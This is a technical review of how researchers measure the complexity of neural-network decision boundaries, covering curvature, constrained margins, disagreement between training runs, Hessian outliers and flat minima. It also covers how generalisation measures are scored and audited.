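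Burfitt and colleagues acknowledge in the abstract that the relationship is less stable in fully connected networks. They conclude that accuracy in these networks is best at a turning point of one of the two volumes. This is a much weaker claim, because the turning point was a minimum near the data on MNIST, a maximum between classes on Fashion-MNIST and a series of minima between classes on CIFAR-10. If any peak or dip in either of two noisy curves counts, one of them will often be close to the best dropout rate by chance.

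### Curvature and distance around an image

In the MNIST networks, the tube volume near the data grew faster than in proportion to ε, and Burfitt and colleagues attribute this to curvature. Others have measured curvature directly. Let F be the score of an image's own class minus that of a neighbouring class, so that F = 0 on the boundary between them. At a boundary point, choose a direction v along the boundary, and cut the boundary with the plane that contains v and the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The cut is a curve, and the size of its curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits it best. The formula is

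curvature along v = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² × ‖∇F‖),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of F with respect to the input. For a circle of radius r, one can take F = x² + y² − r². Then vᵀHv is 2‖v‖² and the gradient has length 2r, so the curvature is 1/r, as it should be. With n inputs, a set of n − 1 numbers, the principal curvatures, describes how the boundary bends in n − 1 perpendicular directions.

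Fawzi and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature for two early convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, at the closest boundary point they could find to each of 1,000 validation images. The boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in only a few. Different images shared many of the curved directions, and noise in those directions changed the network's predictions far more often than noise in other directions.

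Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, extended this to larger networks. Starting from a test image, they searched for the nearest boundary point, then for the nearest one in a direction perpendicular to the first, and so on for 50 directions. They also measured the distance to the boundary in random combinations of these directions. They used 100 test images from CIFAR-10, ten from each class, and measured curvature for 50 of them. They tested ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and the much larger WideResNet-70, and replaced the ReLU units with smooth ones for the curvature measurements.

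The boundary was close to the images in many directions. Moving images a distance of 0.25 in the first direction cut the ordinary network's accuracy from 95.3% to 1.9%, and moving them the same distance in the tenth direction cut it to 10.5%. A step of this size, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, changes each by about one brightness level in 256. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction. This is evidence against the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets or behind thin spikes in the boundary, although in many of the random directions, images left the range of valid pixel values before reaching the boundary.

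After adversarial training, the boundary was further away and flatter. A step of 0.25 in the first direction lowered accuracy only from 90.8% to 79.9%, and a step in the tenth had no effect. The difference in curvature was greatest in the directions where the boundary was closest. Although its boundary was simpler near the data by both measurements, the adversarially trained network was 4.4 points less accurate on new, unaltered images, so a flat and distant boundary does not guarantee a low error.

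Paiton and colleagues conclude that the training method affects distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy does. The two architectures had very similar distances after ordinary training, and the differences between their adversarially trained versions were small compared with the effect of adversarial training. Smaller networks trained on MNIST gave largely consistent results, which varied less across five random starting points than across images. The evidence on curvature in the larger architecture is weaker because they measured it for only ten images. Four CIFAR-10 networks also cannot show whether curvature predicts accuracy among many networks trained in the same way.

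They also argue that earlier papers used incorrect curvature formulas. They tested the formulas on spheres of radius r, where every principal curvature should be 1/r. One formula was sometimes off by several orders of magnitude. Another, which Poole and colleagues published in 2016, had an average error of 0.1 on a sphere of radius 1 in ten dimensions. This formula gives the nine principal curvatures plus an extra zero for the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Comparing that zero with 1 produces an average error of exactly 0.1 over the ten values, so the nine real curvatures were correct. The same reasoning accounts for the errors on the other spheres. The formula printed by Fawzi and colleagues is right only if the gradient has length 1, though their finding that most directions are nearly flat is consistent with the newer measurements.

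### Margins in directions where the data vary

For linear classifiers, learning theory links a large margin (the distance from the data to the boundary) to low error on new data. *Input Margins Can Predict Generalization Too* (Mouton, Theunissen and Davel, 2024) tests whether this holds for deep networks, using the fragmentation study's benchmark of 550 trained networks in eight groups. All the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, so ranking them by test accuracy is essentially the same as ranking them by generalisation gap.

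A quick estimate of the margin divides the lead of the correct class i over another class j by the rate at which that lead shrinks:

margin ≈ (fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)) / ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇fⱼ(x)‖.

The estimate is exact for a linear classifier but can be poor for deep networks. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found the estimate for their ships-and-planes network too small by a factor of two for very close boundaries, and by a factor of 20 or more for some distant ones. An iterative version takes a step of the estimated length, estimates again and repeats until it reaches the boundary.

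The plain margin, averaged over up to 5,000 training images per network, predicted test accuracy poorly. Its rank correlation with test accuracy averaged 0.24 and was negative in two groups. Imprecise estimates do not explain this weak result, because the average correlation fell to 0.09 with the more exact iterative method in a preprint of the paper, *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023).

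Mouton and colleagues argue that the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction in which real images hardly vary. In MNIST, for example, the pixels at the edge of the image are black in every training example. A network's output may be very sensitive to changes in those pixels, but this doesn't affect its accuracy if the pixels never change.

The plain margin can be misleading, as an example with two inputs shows. Suppose x₂ is 0 in all real data. The classifiers f(x) = x₁ and g(x) = x₁ + 10x₂ then give the same label to every real input. At the point (1, 0), however, the margin is 1 for f but only about 0.1 for g, because a small change in x₂ changes g's label. If only x₁ may change, both margins are 1.

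The constrained margin applies this idea to images by measuring the distance to the boundary when the image may move only along the first few principal components of the training data, the directions in which the images vary most. Mouton and colleagues used between three and eight components, depending on the data set. The quick estimate of this margin replaces the gradient difference in the denominator with its projection onto those components. Their main results use the iterative method.

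The table gives the rank correlation between average margin and test accuracy in each group. VGG, NiN and FCN are network architectures, and CINIC-10 is a data set of small photographs, like CIFAR-10. The last column uses distances in the space of the first hidden layer's outputs instead of pixel space.

| Networks and data | Constrained margin | Plain margin | First-layer margin |
|---|---|---|---|
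| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| NiN, house numbers | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| FCN, CINIC-10, with batch normalisation | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| FCN, CINIC-10, without it | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| NiN, flowers | 0.80 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| NiN, pets | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| VGG, Fashion-MNIST | 0.60 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| NiN, CIFAR-10 with altered images | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.71 |
| Average | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.51 |

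Two further checks support the explanation. In the preprint, adding components to the search lowered the correlation in both groups tested, until it matched that of the plain margin. In the published paper, Mouton and colleagues also used blocks of ten components from further down the list. The margin predicted accuracy less well for blocks along which the images varied less, and the correlation eventually became negative in both groups tested.

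On the benchmark's four final-testing groups, the constrained margin had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.54 and 0.66 for the two measures taken on planes through the data. On the competition's own metric, it scored 27.3 on these groups, compared with 22.9 for the winning entry. But the constrained margin measures distance to the boundary, and a flat boundary can be as far from an image as a jagged one, so the measure's success is only indirect evidence that complexity matters.

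The constrained margin also depends on network depth. Among the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, those with two convolutional layers and those with six followed separate trends, so the same margin could correspond to different accuracies. No single training setting explained the low correlation in the worst group, 0.23. Using more components raised that group's correlation, but never above 0.4, even with 270 components.

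Choosing directions by variance could also fail. If two classes differed only in a faint detail while the lighting varied greatly between images, the first components would describe the lighting and the constrained margin would not reflect the detail. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that one could construct such a data set, but they found no sign of the problem in the natural images they tested.

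## Inferring complexity from disagreement between runs and from the loss surface

Two other proposals infer complexity without searching for points on the boundary. Lei, He and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary*, train the same network several times and compare the labels each run predicts. Sabanayagam, Behrens and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary*, examine the curvature of the training loss around the final weights. With both methods, it is hard to show that the result reflects the boundary's complexity rather than something else, such as the network's error or confidence.

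### How often two runs disagree

The initial weights and the order of the examples are random in training, so two runs can produce different networks. Lei and colleagues define algorithm variability as the probability that two runs of the same training procedure, on the same training set, give a new input different labels. This is the share of inputs that lie between the two runs' decision boundaries. The measure needs no true labels. It passes the invariance test because it depends only on predictions, but it describes a training procedure rather than a single network.

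Lei and colleagues trained three architectures (VGG-16, ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used normal training with cropped and flipped images, the same training without cropping and flipping, and adversarial training, with ten runs for each combination of architecture, data set and training method. They compared the runs on 100,000 new artificial images from a network trained to imitate the data set. Combinations with lower variability had higher test accuracy. Cropping and flipping lowered variability, while adversarial training raised it and lowered accuracy.

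Three further experiments used residual networks on the same data sets:

- **Training time:** variability and test error followed very similar curves from epoch to epoch, and variability fell over the course of training.
- **Sample size:** both fell as the training set grew from 2,000 to 50,000 images.
- **Label noise:** when 20% of the training images had random labels, the same ones in every run, variability fell, rose and fell again during training, as did test error. Lei and colleagues suggest that fitting the mislabelled images first disturbs the boundary and that their influence later weakens.

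They also compared 25 plain convolutional networks and 25 residual networks of different widths and depths. The rank correlation between variability and test accuracy was stronger than 0.9, and variability was a better predictor of accuracy than the marginal likelihood, a Bayesian score for choosing between models without test data.

### Complexity or just error?

When two runs disagree about an image, at least one of them is wrong, so the disagreement can be at most twice the average error. Lei and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version. If V is the algorithm variability, then

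average error ≥ 1 − √(1 − V).

A variability of 10%, for example, implies an error of at least 5.1%. This is only a lower limit, so low variability does not guarantee low error. A procedure that produced the same inaccurate network every time would have zero variability.

In practice, test error and disagreement are much closer than this limit requires. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same data with different starting weights or a different order of examples. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of house-number photographs, the test error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement. This held even for networks that were trained on only 2,000 CIFAR-10 images and got more than half of the test images wrong.

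The proposed explanation is calibration, meaning that the share of runs that choose a label matches how often that label is right. Suppose 80% of runs label each image in some group "cat" and the rest label it "dog", and 80% of the images really are cats. A random run mistakes a cat for a dog on 0.8 × 0.2 of the images and a dog for a cat on 0.2 × 0.8, so it is wrong on 32% of them. Two random runs disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 of the images, which is also 32%. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) gives a short proof of the general result.

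Calibration does not always hold. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, found that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, when an error estimate would be most useful. Checking calibration on new data also requires labels.

Still, if disagreement nearly equals error in the networks that Lei and colleagues studied, a strong correlation between the two is not evidence that complexity causes error. Jiang and colleagues report that Nakkiran and Bansal had already observed this near-equality in models other than neural networks, including decision trees, using separate training sets for the two runs.

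A simple boundary can also have high variability. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true label changes at 0.5, and each run's boundary falls at a random point between 0.4 and 0.6. The boundary is always a single point, but two runs disagree on 6.7% of inputs on average, and the average error is 5%. Conversely, a boundary with 50 crossings would have zero variability if every run reproduced it.

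In real networks trained adversarially, variability followed the error rather than the shape of the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training made the boundary flatter near the data and lowered accuracy. If variability measured geometric complexity, one would expect it to fall, but Lei and colleagues found that it rose.

Algorithm variability can still be useful. Two networks with the same accuracy can have quite different boundaries, as a drawing in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) illustrates, and comparing their predictions reveals the difference. But this variability is better understood as an estimate of error that needs no labels than as a measure of complexity.

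### Rebuilding the boundary from part of the data

Lei and colleagues also define data variability, which is arguably a better measure of complexity. It compares a network trained on all m examples with another trained from scratch on a fraction η of them, chosen to make the two networks agree as closely as possible. If the networks label a fraction ε of new inputs differently, the boundary has (ε, η)-data variability. A few well-chosen examples may be enough to determine a straight boundary in the plane, while a boundary with 50 folds probably needs examples near every fold.

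Lei and colleagues prefer this definition to curvature. They argue that a strongly curved boundary results from a hard task and does not cause bad predictions, so one should not study the boundary's shape without the data. However, chance still affects their measure. When η is 1, both networks train on the same examples, and ε equals the algorithm variability.

Finding the best subset would require trying every one, so Lei and colleagues used a method that ranks training examples by importance. They trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with five sizes of training set and η from 0.1 to 1. With larger training sets, ε fell faster as η rose, so a smaller fraction was enough to reproduce the labels. But a tenth of 50,000 images is 5,000, which is more than the whole of the smallest training set, so the curves may reflect the number of examples more than the shape of the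 boundary.

### From data variability to a bound

Lei and colleagues use data variability to prove a generalisation bound of order

1/√m + ε + η log(1/η).

The proof treats the examples outside the subset as a test set for the retrained network. It has three steps:

1. **Error on the left-out examples.** Under an assumption discussed below, the retrained network's error on them is at most Ω, which is ε plus a small allowance for chance.
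2. **Error on new inputs.** The left-out examples are not a fair test set, because the choice of subset depended on the data. The guarantee must therefore hold for every possible subset at once. There are at most (e/η)^(ηm) of them, and the logarithm of this number, divided by m, is η log(e/η). This quantity is the main part of a penalty Δ.
3. **Back to the original network.** The two networks disagree on a fraction ε of inputs, so their errors differ by at most ε.

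For η up to 0.5, the full statement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

error on unseen data ≤ Ω + √(4ΩΔ) + 8Δ + ε,

where

Ω = ε + √(log(1/δ) / (2(1 − η)m))

Δ = η log(e/η) + log(2/δ)/m.

Take the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and suppose that 30% of them are enough to reproduce 95% of the labels, so ε = 0.05 and η = 0.3. The short expression gives 0.004 + 0.05 + 0.361, or about 0.42, which looks like a meaningful limit of 42%. But it leaves out the constants. With δ = 0.05, Ω is 0.057 and Δ is 0.661, so the four terms of the theorem are

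0.057 + 0.387 + 5.290 + 0.05 = 5.78.

An error can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous. Almost all of it comes from the penalty for choosing the subset.

With ε still at 0.05, the bound falls below 1 only when η is less than about 1.9%, or roughly 940 images. The networks that Jiang and colleagues trained on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images had errors of 50–60%. A network that is wrong on half the images must disagree with an accurate one on nearly half of them, so a subset of 940 images, even a well-chosen one, is very unlikely to reproduce 95% of the labels.

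The first step also relies on the strong assumption that, for every left-out example, the retrained networks choose the correct label most often. This is false for random labels, because a network trained on some of them can only guess the rest. The bound assumes a good deal of generalisation from the start, so it does not explain why networks generalise with true labels but not with random ones. Measuring the error on the left-out examples directly would avoid the assumption, but the large penalty would remain.

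### Boundary sections in the Hessian

Sabanayagam and colleagues start from the Hessian of the training loss, whose largest eigenvalue is the sharpness. Each eigenvector is a direction in weight space, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. In a trained classifier, most eigenvalues are close to zero, while a few, called outliers, are much larger. Earlier work had found about as many outliers as classes.

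For any input, Sabanayagam and colleagues treat the network's predicted label as correct and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. They then measure the gradient's alignment with each eigenvector of the Hessian as the cosine of the angle between them. Their simplest example has five training points on a line, a decision boundary consisting of two points, and a Hessian with two outlier eigenvalues. Gradients at inputs near one boundary point align almost perfectly with the top eigenvector, and gradients near the other align with the second. In larger examples with two-dimensional inputs, gradients along the whole boundary aligned with at least one of the top few eigenvectors.

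The usual loss for classification helps to explain this. For two classes, let s = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))) be the probability that the network assigns to the positive class. When the network fits the data well,

Hessian ≈ average over training points of s(1 − s) ∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ,

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. (*Deconstructing the Goldilocks Zone of Neural Network Initialization* (2024) gives the corresponding formula for more classes.) The factor s(1 − s) is 0.25 on the boundary, where f(x) = 0, but only 0.0066 where f(x) = 5. A training point near the boundary can therefore count almost 40 times as much as one that the network classifies confidently. Points beside the same section of the boundary tend to have similar gradients, which add up to one large eigenvalue, while points beside a distant section contribute in another direction.

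The formula also fits the finding that the top eigenvector corresponds to the section of the boundary with the narrowest margin. Sabanayagam and colleagues use this to estimate the margin. They search for an input whose gradient aligns as closely as possible with the top eigenvector. This input should lie on the boundary, so they measure its distance from the training points with the strongest positive and negative alignment.

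The alignment changes sign at the boundary by definition, so this result, which they stress, is weaker evidence than it looks. The gradient they use points one way along ∇f(x) when the predicted label is positive and the opposite way when it is negative, so its alignment with almost any fixed direction changes sign at the boundary. In their own checks, even random directions sometimes traced the boundary faintly, with alignments of about 0.01. The informative result is that alignments with the top eigenvectors were close to 1.

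### Counting eigenvectors

Sabanayagam and colleagues claim that a more complex boundary produces more outliers. To test this, they deliberately trained networks badly. They either trained a network on random labels before switching to the true ones, which they call adversarial initialisation (unrelated to adversarial training), or started from very large weights. On two-dimensional data with three classes, normal training gave a fairly simple boundary and two outliers, while adversarial initialisation gave a much more intricate boundary and more outliers.

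They turn this into a score, which is the share of eigenvectors whose average absolute alignment with the gradients of the training points exceeds about 0.01, a threshold set by the alignments of random directions. A lower score should mean a simpler boundary. The table gives the score and the sharpness, each averaged over five runs. "Bad start" means adversarial initialisation, and Iris is a small data set with four measurements of each flower.

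| Data | Score, normal | Score, bad start | Sharpness, normal | Sharpness, bad start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian clusters, three classes | 0.055 | 0.156 | 0.114 | 0.002 |
| Concentric circles | 0.044 | 0.059 | 4.97 | 0.44 |
| Half-moons | 0.036 | 0.072 | 2.96 | 0.02 |
| Gaussian clusters, four classes | 0.053 | 0.118 | 7.10 | 2.65 |
| Iris | 0.031 | 0.094 | 65.0 | 5.9 |
| MNIST digits 0, 1, 7 | 0.037 | 0.109 | 3.76 | 0.48 |
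| MNIST digits 1, 7, 9 | 0.045 | 0.209 | 8.27 | 1.61 |
| MNIST digits 0, 1, 7, 9 | 0.043 | 0.110 | 13.3 | 0.95 |
| MNIST digits 1, 3, 7, 9 | 0.077 | 0.135 | 6.87 | 0.84 |

The score was higher after a bad start on all nine data sets. But normal training is easy to distinguish from a procedure designed to go wrong, and the MNIST subsets contained only a few hundred images per digit. Sabanayagam and colleagues could not see the boundary for Iris or MNIST, so they inferred its complexity from how they had trained the network. Their tables of scores also omit test accuracies, so we can't tell whether the score would rank ordinary networks correctly.

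The score is also not a literal count of boundary sections. The networks had around 100,000 weights, so a score of 0.055 corresponds to thousands of eigenvectors, but the spectrum for those data had only two outliers.

Two of their experiments show its limits. In the first, large initial weights made the boundary for the four-class clusters more intricate in places with little training data. Because the score depends on gradients at the training points, its average rose only from 0.053 to 0.059, less than the spread between runs. In the second, they trained two networks on a checkerboard of clusters, one with a nearly straight boundary and a narrow margin, and the other with a more bent boundary and a wide margin. Both had two outliers, and the network with the more bent boundary scored slightly lower (0.043 against 0.046).

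### Other sources of outliers

The older explanation attributes the outliers to the classes. According to *Hessian Surgery* (2026), Papyan predicted that C classes would produce C − 1 large eigenvalues and one smaller one, because the average gradient differs from class to class. In a trained ResNet-50, *Hessian Surgery* found eight clear outliers, each more than a thousand times the typical eigenvalue.

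The same pattern appears in language models, where each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is a class. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (2026) found a clear break in the spectrum near the vocabulary size when training used small batches. The eigenvectors above the break lay mostly in the layer that scores the tokens. With batches of 1,024, extreme outliers appeared in a different type of layer, so the training settings also affect the spectrum.

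The number of classes doesn't fully explain the outliers, since a bad start produced more of them without adding a class. Outliers also don't require a complex boundary. In *Depth, Not Data*, Deng, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied deep linear networks, which have several layers but no ReLU units and so compute a linear function. They used a squared-error loss and data that varied equally in every direction. If the network has to learn r independent directions, their theory predicts r² large eigenvalues, each about L times as large as the other non-zero ones, where L is the number of layers. With r = 10, there would be 100 large eigenvalues, even though a linear function can only separate two classes with a flat boundary. The gap between the two groups of eigenvalues is much smaller than in the ResNet-50, so depth alone doesn't explain the outliers there. But because depth can produce outliers,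 a count of large eigenvalues is hard to interpret unless the networks being compared have the same architecture.

### The dispute over flat minima

In the table above, the badly trained networks had much lower sharpness than the normal ones. This contradicts the popular idea that networks generalise better at flat minima, where the loss changes little when the weights move. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) traces this idea to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, who argued in 1997 that flat minima correspond to simpler models. The weights at a flat minimum can be stored less precisely without raising the loss, so the model takes fewer bits to describe. In 2017, Keskar and colleagues linked sharpness to the poorer generalisation of large-batch training, with influential evidence that large batches tend to lead to sharper minima than small ones.

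In the same year, Dinh and colleagues objected that one can change the sharpness of a ReLU network without changing its function. Take a network with a single hidden unit,

f(x) = a max(0, wx),

and one training example, x = 1, with target 1. With half the squared error as the loss, every pair of positive weights with aw = 1 fits perfectly, and the sharpness is a² + w². It is 2 when a = w = 1, but about 100 when a = 10 and w = 0.1. Both networks give the same output for every input, so a sharp minimum can generalise exactly as well as a flat one. Sharpness fails the invariance test.

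Researchers responded with versions of sharpness that this rescaling does not affect. One is relative flatness, which combines the last layer's curvature with the size of its weights. Sabanayagam and colleagues say that their score is also invariant. When they rescaled one network, the top eigenvectors still traced the boundary, but the signs and sizes of the alignments changed. The score depends on how many alignments exceed a fixed threshold, so this experiment does not show that the score is always invariant.

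Invariant measures have not settled the dispute. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) used relative flatness and another measure designed to be unaffected by rescaling. They also measured how much the loss changed after small random changes to the weights. In artificial two-class tasks, sharpness increased as they narrowed the gap between the classes, even though the networks still generalised perfectly. This would be expected if points close to the boundary contribute most of the curvature, and it suggests that sharpness can reflect a narrow margin without any overfitting.

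They then trained larger image networks on CIFAR and a small version of ImageNet. Weight decay, altering the training images, and sharpness-aware minimisation (a training method meant to find flat minima) often led to both sharper minima and better generalisation than training without them. Among networks trained without any of these methods, though, those at flatter minima tended to have smaller generalisation gaps.

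### Flat networks that overfit

Dinh and colleagues showed that sharp minima can generalise, but they did not show that flat minima can fail to generalise. Rescaling cannot make a minimum arbitrarily flat; in the example with one hidden unit, the sharpness is always at least 2. Qiao and Wang (2025) show in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* that flat minima can fail to generalise in networks with one input and one hidden layer.

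They place n training points evenly between −1 and 1 and allow any labels, including random ones. They then construct a network whose output is +γ at every positive point and −γ at every negative one, and almost linear in between. With the logistic loss, the usual loss for two classes, its sharpness is at most a constant times

(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ).

With ten points, this expression is 0.045 for γ = 10 and 0.000004 for γ = 20. If the labels alternate, the boundary has nine points, one in each gap, for any γ. Making the network more confident can therefore bring the sharpness arbitrarily close to zero without moving the boundary. This happens because the factor s(1 − s) in the Hessian shrinks towards zero as the network becomes confident about every training point. Confidence may also explain some of the low sharpness after a bad start, because Sabanayagam and colleagues had trained those networks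 for longer.

Squared error does not have this loophole, because its curvature with respect to the output is constant. Qiao and others had earlier proved that, in one dimension, flat solutions cannot overfit noisy data under squared error. The region-count theorem of Li and colleagues also uses squared error, so its inference from low sharpness to few active units does not carry over directly to the logistic loss.

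Flatness still helps where the network is uncertain. Qiao and Wang call a training point uncertain if the size of the network's output there is below a chosen threshold. Between the leftmost and rightmost uncertain points, low sharpness limits the total change in the function's slope, most strongly in the middle. If the network also predicts reasonably well overall and fits the data in that region at least as well as the true function does, its excess loss there shrinks roughly as n^(−2/5), which is close to the best possible rate. The requirement that it predict reasonably well overall excludes the confident, overfitted solutions.

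Their experiments agree with both parts of this result. They trained networks with 400 hidden units on 80, 160 or 400 noisy examples, for which the true probability of a positive label was always between 27% and 73%. With large learning rates, gradient descent found flat, simple functions close to the true one. With small learning rates, it found sharper functions with more bends, which overfitted. This setting is favourable to flatness because the labels are uncertain everywhere.

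With only ten examples and coin-toss labels, a network with 20 hidden units and a learning rate of 1 fitted every label after 100,000 steps. The sharpness fell towards zero instead of settling near 2/η, which is 2 here. With more data, networks started from random weights did not usually end up this way. But when Qiao and Wang started a network from weights that already fitted 80 noisy labels confidently, gradient descent slowly made it even more confident.

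## Whether the correlations can be trusted

Most of the evidence for measures of boundary complexity is correlational. Researchers train a collection of networks, compute the measure for each, and check whether networks with higher values generalise worse. The correlation reached 0.98 for the region count on CIFAR-10. But a correlation can disappear in a different collection of networks, and even one that persists does not show that a complex boundary causes errors. Researchers have studied both problems mainly with measures based on a network's weights or the curvature of its loss, but much of what they learned also applies to boundary measures.

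### How to score a measure

Suppose someone trains 27 networks, one for each combination of three learning rates, three batch sizes and three strengths of weight decay, as Li and colleagues did for the region count. Suppose also that the learning rate alone determines both the complexity measure and the generalisation gap, apart from a little independent noise in each.

A pair of networks agrees if the one with the higher measure also has the larger generalisation gap. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs that agree minus the share that disagree. Of the 351 pairs here, 243 have different learning rates, and all of these agree. The other 108 have the same learning rate, and about half of them agree. The correlation is therefore about 243/351, or 0.69, even though the measure is useless for comparing networks with the same learning rate.

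Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, proposed a stricter score. They compare only networks that differ in a single setting, compute the rank correlation for each setting, and average the results. In the example, the correlation is 1 for the learning rate and about 0 for the other two settings, so the score is 0.33. Among their own networks, a measure that depended only on depth would have an overall correlation of 0.362 but a score of 0.11.

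They also used conditional mutual information to look for common causes. This is how much information the direction of a change in the measure gives about the direction of the change in the gap, among networks that share the values of up to two settings. They scaled it from 0 to 1 and kept the lowest value over all choices of shared settings. In the example, the score is about 0 because the measure gives no information about the gap once the learning rate is fixed.

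Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that averages can hide failures. They took one change at a time, such as increasing the depth from three layers to four with everything else fixed, and trained ten networks with each setting from different random starting points. Over the 100 resulting pairs, they recorded how often the measure wrongly predicted which network would generalise better. A measure's final score was its worst result over all such changes. A measure that was wrong about half the time when only the batch size changed would therefore score no better than a coin toss, even if it did well on every other change.

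### The comparisons of 2019 and 2020

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each. Repeats and a second data set, of house numbers, brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped training every network at the same loss, because even small differences in training loss helped to predict the generalisation gap. They compared over 40 measures, including two that later studies examined closely.

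The path norm is the square root of a sum over all paths through the network from an input to an output, where each path contributes the product of its squared weights. For f(x) = a max(0, wx), the path norm is |aw|, so making a ten times larger and w ten times smaller leaves it unchanged. These studies divide the path norm by √n, where n is the number of training examples.

A PAC-Bayes bound starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights that one chooses before seeing the data. After training, one adds random noise to the weights and bounds the average error of the resulting networks. The bound becomes weaker as their distribution moves away from the prior, and stronger with more training data. With a prior centred on zero and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, it leads to the measure

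√[ (‖w‖²/(4σ²) + log(n/δ) + 10) / n ],

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues chose the largest σ that kept the noisy networks' training error at or below 10%. At a flat minimum, σ can be large, which makes the measure small.

The table gives rank correlations with the gap on CIFAR-10. The spectral measure is based on how much each layer can stretch its input. The sharpness measure uses the worst change to the weights instead of a random one, and scales the change to the size of each weight. The last row uses the true gap plus random noise of standard deviation 0.02, to indicate what a good score would be.

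| Measure | Overall | One setting at a time | Depth only | Learning rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | −0.18 | −0.15 | −0.91 | 0 |
| Spectral | −0.54 | −0.43 | −0.91 | −0.67 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.05 |
| PAC-Bayes | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Sharpness, scaled to the weights | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| True gap with noise | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The scaled sharpness measure did best, while the spectral measure ranked the networks largely backwards. The path norm's good overall score came mostly from depth, and it was almost useless for predicting the effect of the learning rate.

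Dziugaite and colleagues tested 24 of these measures on about 1.6 million pairs of networks, varying the learning rate, width, depth, data set and number of training examples. Each measure failed on at least one type of change, predicting its effect wrongly in all 100 pairs. Most measures predicted the effect of more training data well, but none was reliable for width or depth. Width was hard to test because it affected the gap so little that only 328 of 4,000 changes stood out from the noise.

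Judging a measure by one failure among so many changes is harsh. On the house numbers alone, some measures were fairly reliable for 90% of the changes. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, later proved that no bound of a common type can be accurate for every training algorithm and data distribution, so some failures are unavoidable. The disagreement between the two studies is a more practical concern. On CIFAR-10, Dziugaite and colleagues found no measure that predicted the effect of depth much better than chance on average, whereas the 2019 study had found several. Most of the earlier networks used dropout and the later ones did not, which may explain the difference.

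The Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning competition of 2020 tried to make such comparisons fairer. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned one number (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). They could download two groups of networks and see how their code scored on two others. Scores on four hidden groups decided the winner, which limited how far entrants could tune a measure to the test networks.

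The winning entry, described in *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020), combined a measure of how tightly the network's internal features cluster by class with the network's error on averages of two training images with the same label. This error is close to a boundary measure, because if the network classifies both images correctly but not their average, the line segment between them must leave the region for that class.

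The winning entry scored 22.9 out of 100 on conditional mutual information, averaged over the hidden groups. *Input margins can predict generalization too* reports that its scores on those groups ranged from 9.2 on Fashion-MNIST to 44.0 on flowers, and that it scored 0 on one of the development groups. The metric also does not depend on the direction of the relationship, so a measure that consistently ranks networks backwards can score well. Among the norm-based measures in the 2019 study's main results, the spectral measure had the highest conditional mutual information despite its negative correlations.

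### An audit for fragility

These comparisons check which way a measure moves, but not how far. In an audit released in October 2025 and revised in 2026, Zhang and Louis tested whether measures stay steady when small changes in training barely affect the test error. They varied the number of training examples, the training time and the share of wrong labels, usually with a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST.

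The path norm failed all three tests. The optimiser and learning rate affected its trend as well as its size. Under stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, the norm fell steadily as the training set grew. Under Adam, it moved up and down at one learning rate and fell by four orders of magnitude at a tenth of that rate.

Zhang and Louis tested the effect of training time by tracking the measures after training accuracy reached 100%. The path norm slowly declined with SGD but kept rising with Adam, although the two networks had similar test errors. They suggest that Adam keeps increasing the size of the output scores after the network has fitted the data. That can't be the whole explanation, because they saw the same pattern after dividing the path norm by the output margin. If only the output scores grew, the path norm and the margin would grow by the same factor, and their ratio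 would not change.

The label-noise test used networks trained on 10,000 images sorted into two classes, with a growing share of the labels corrupted. With SGD, the path norm fell as more labels were corrupted at a learning rate of 0.001, but rose at a learning rate of 0.1. Testing only one learning rate could therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from testing only the other.

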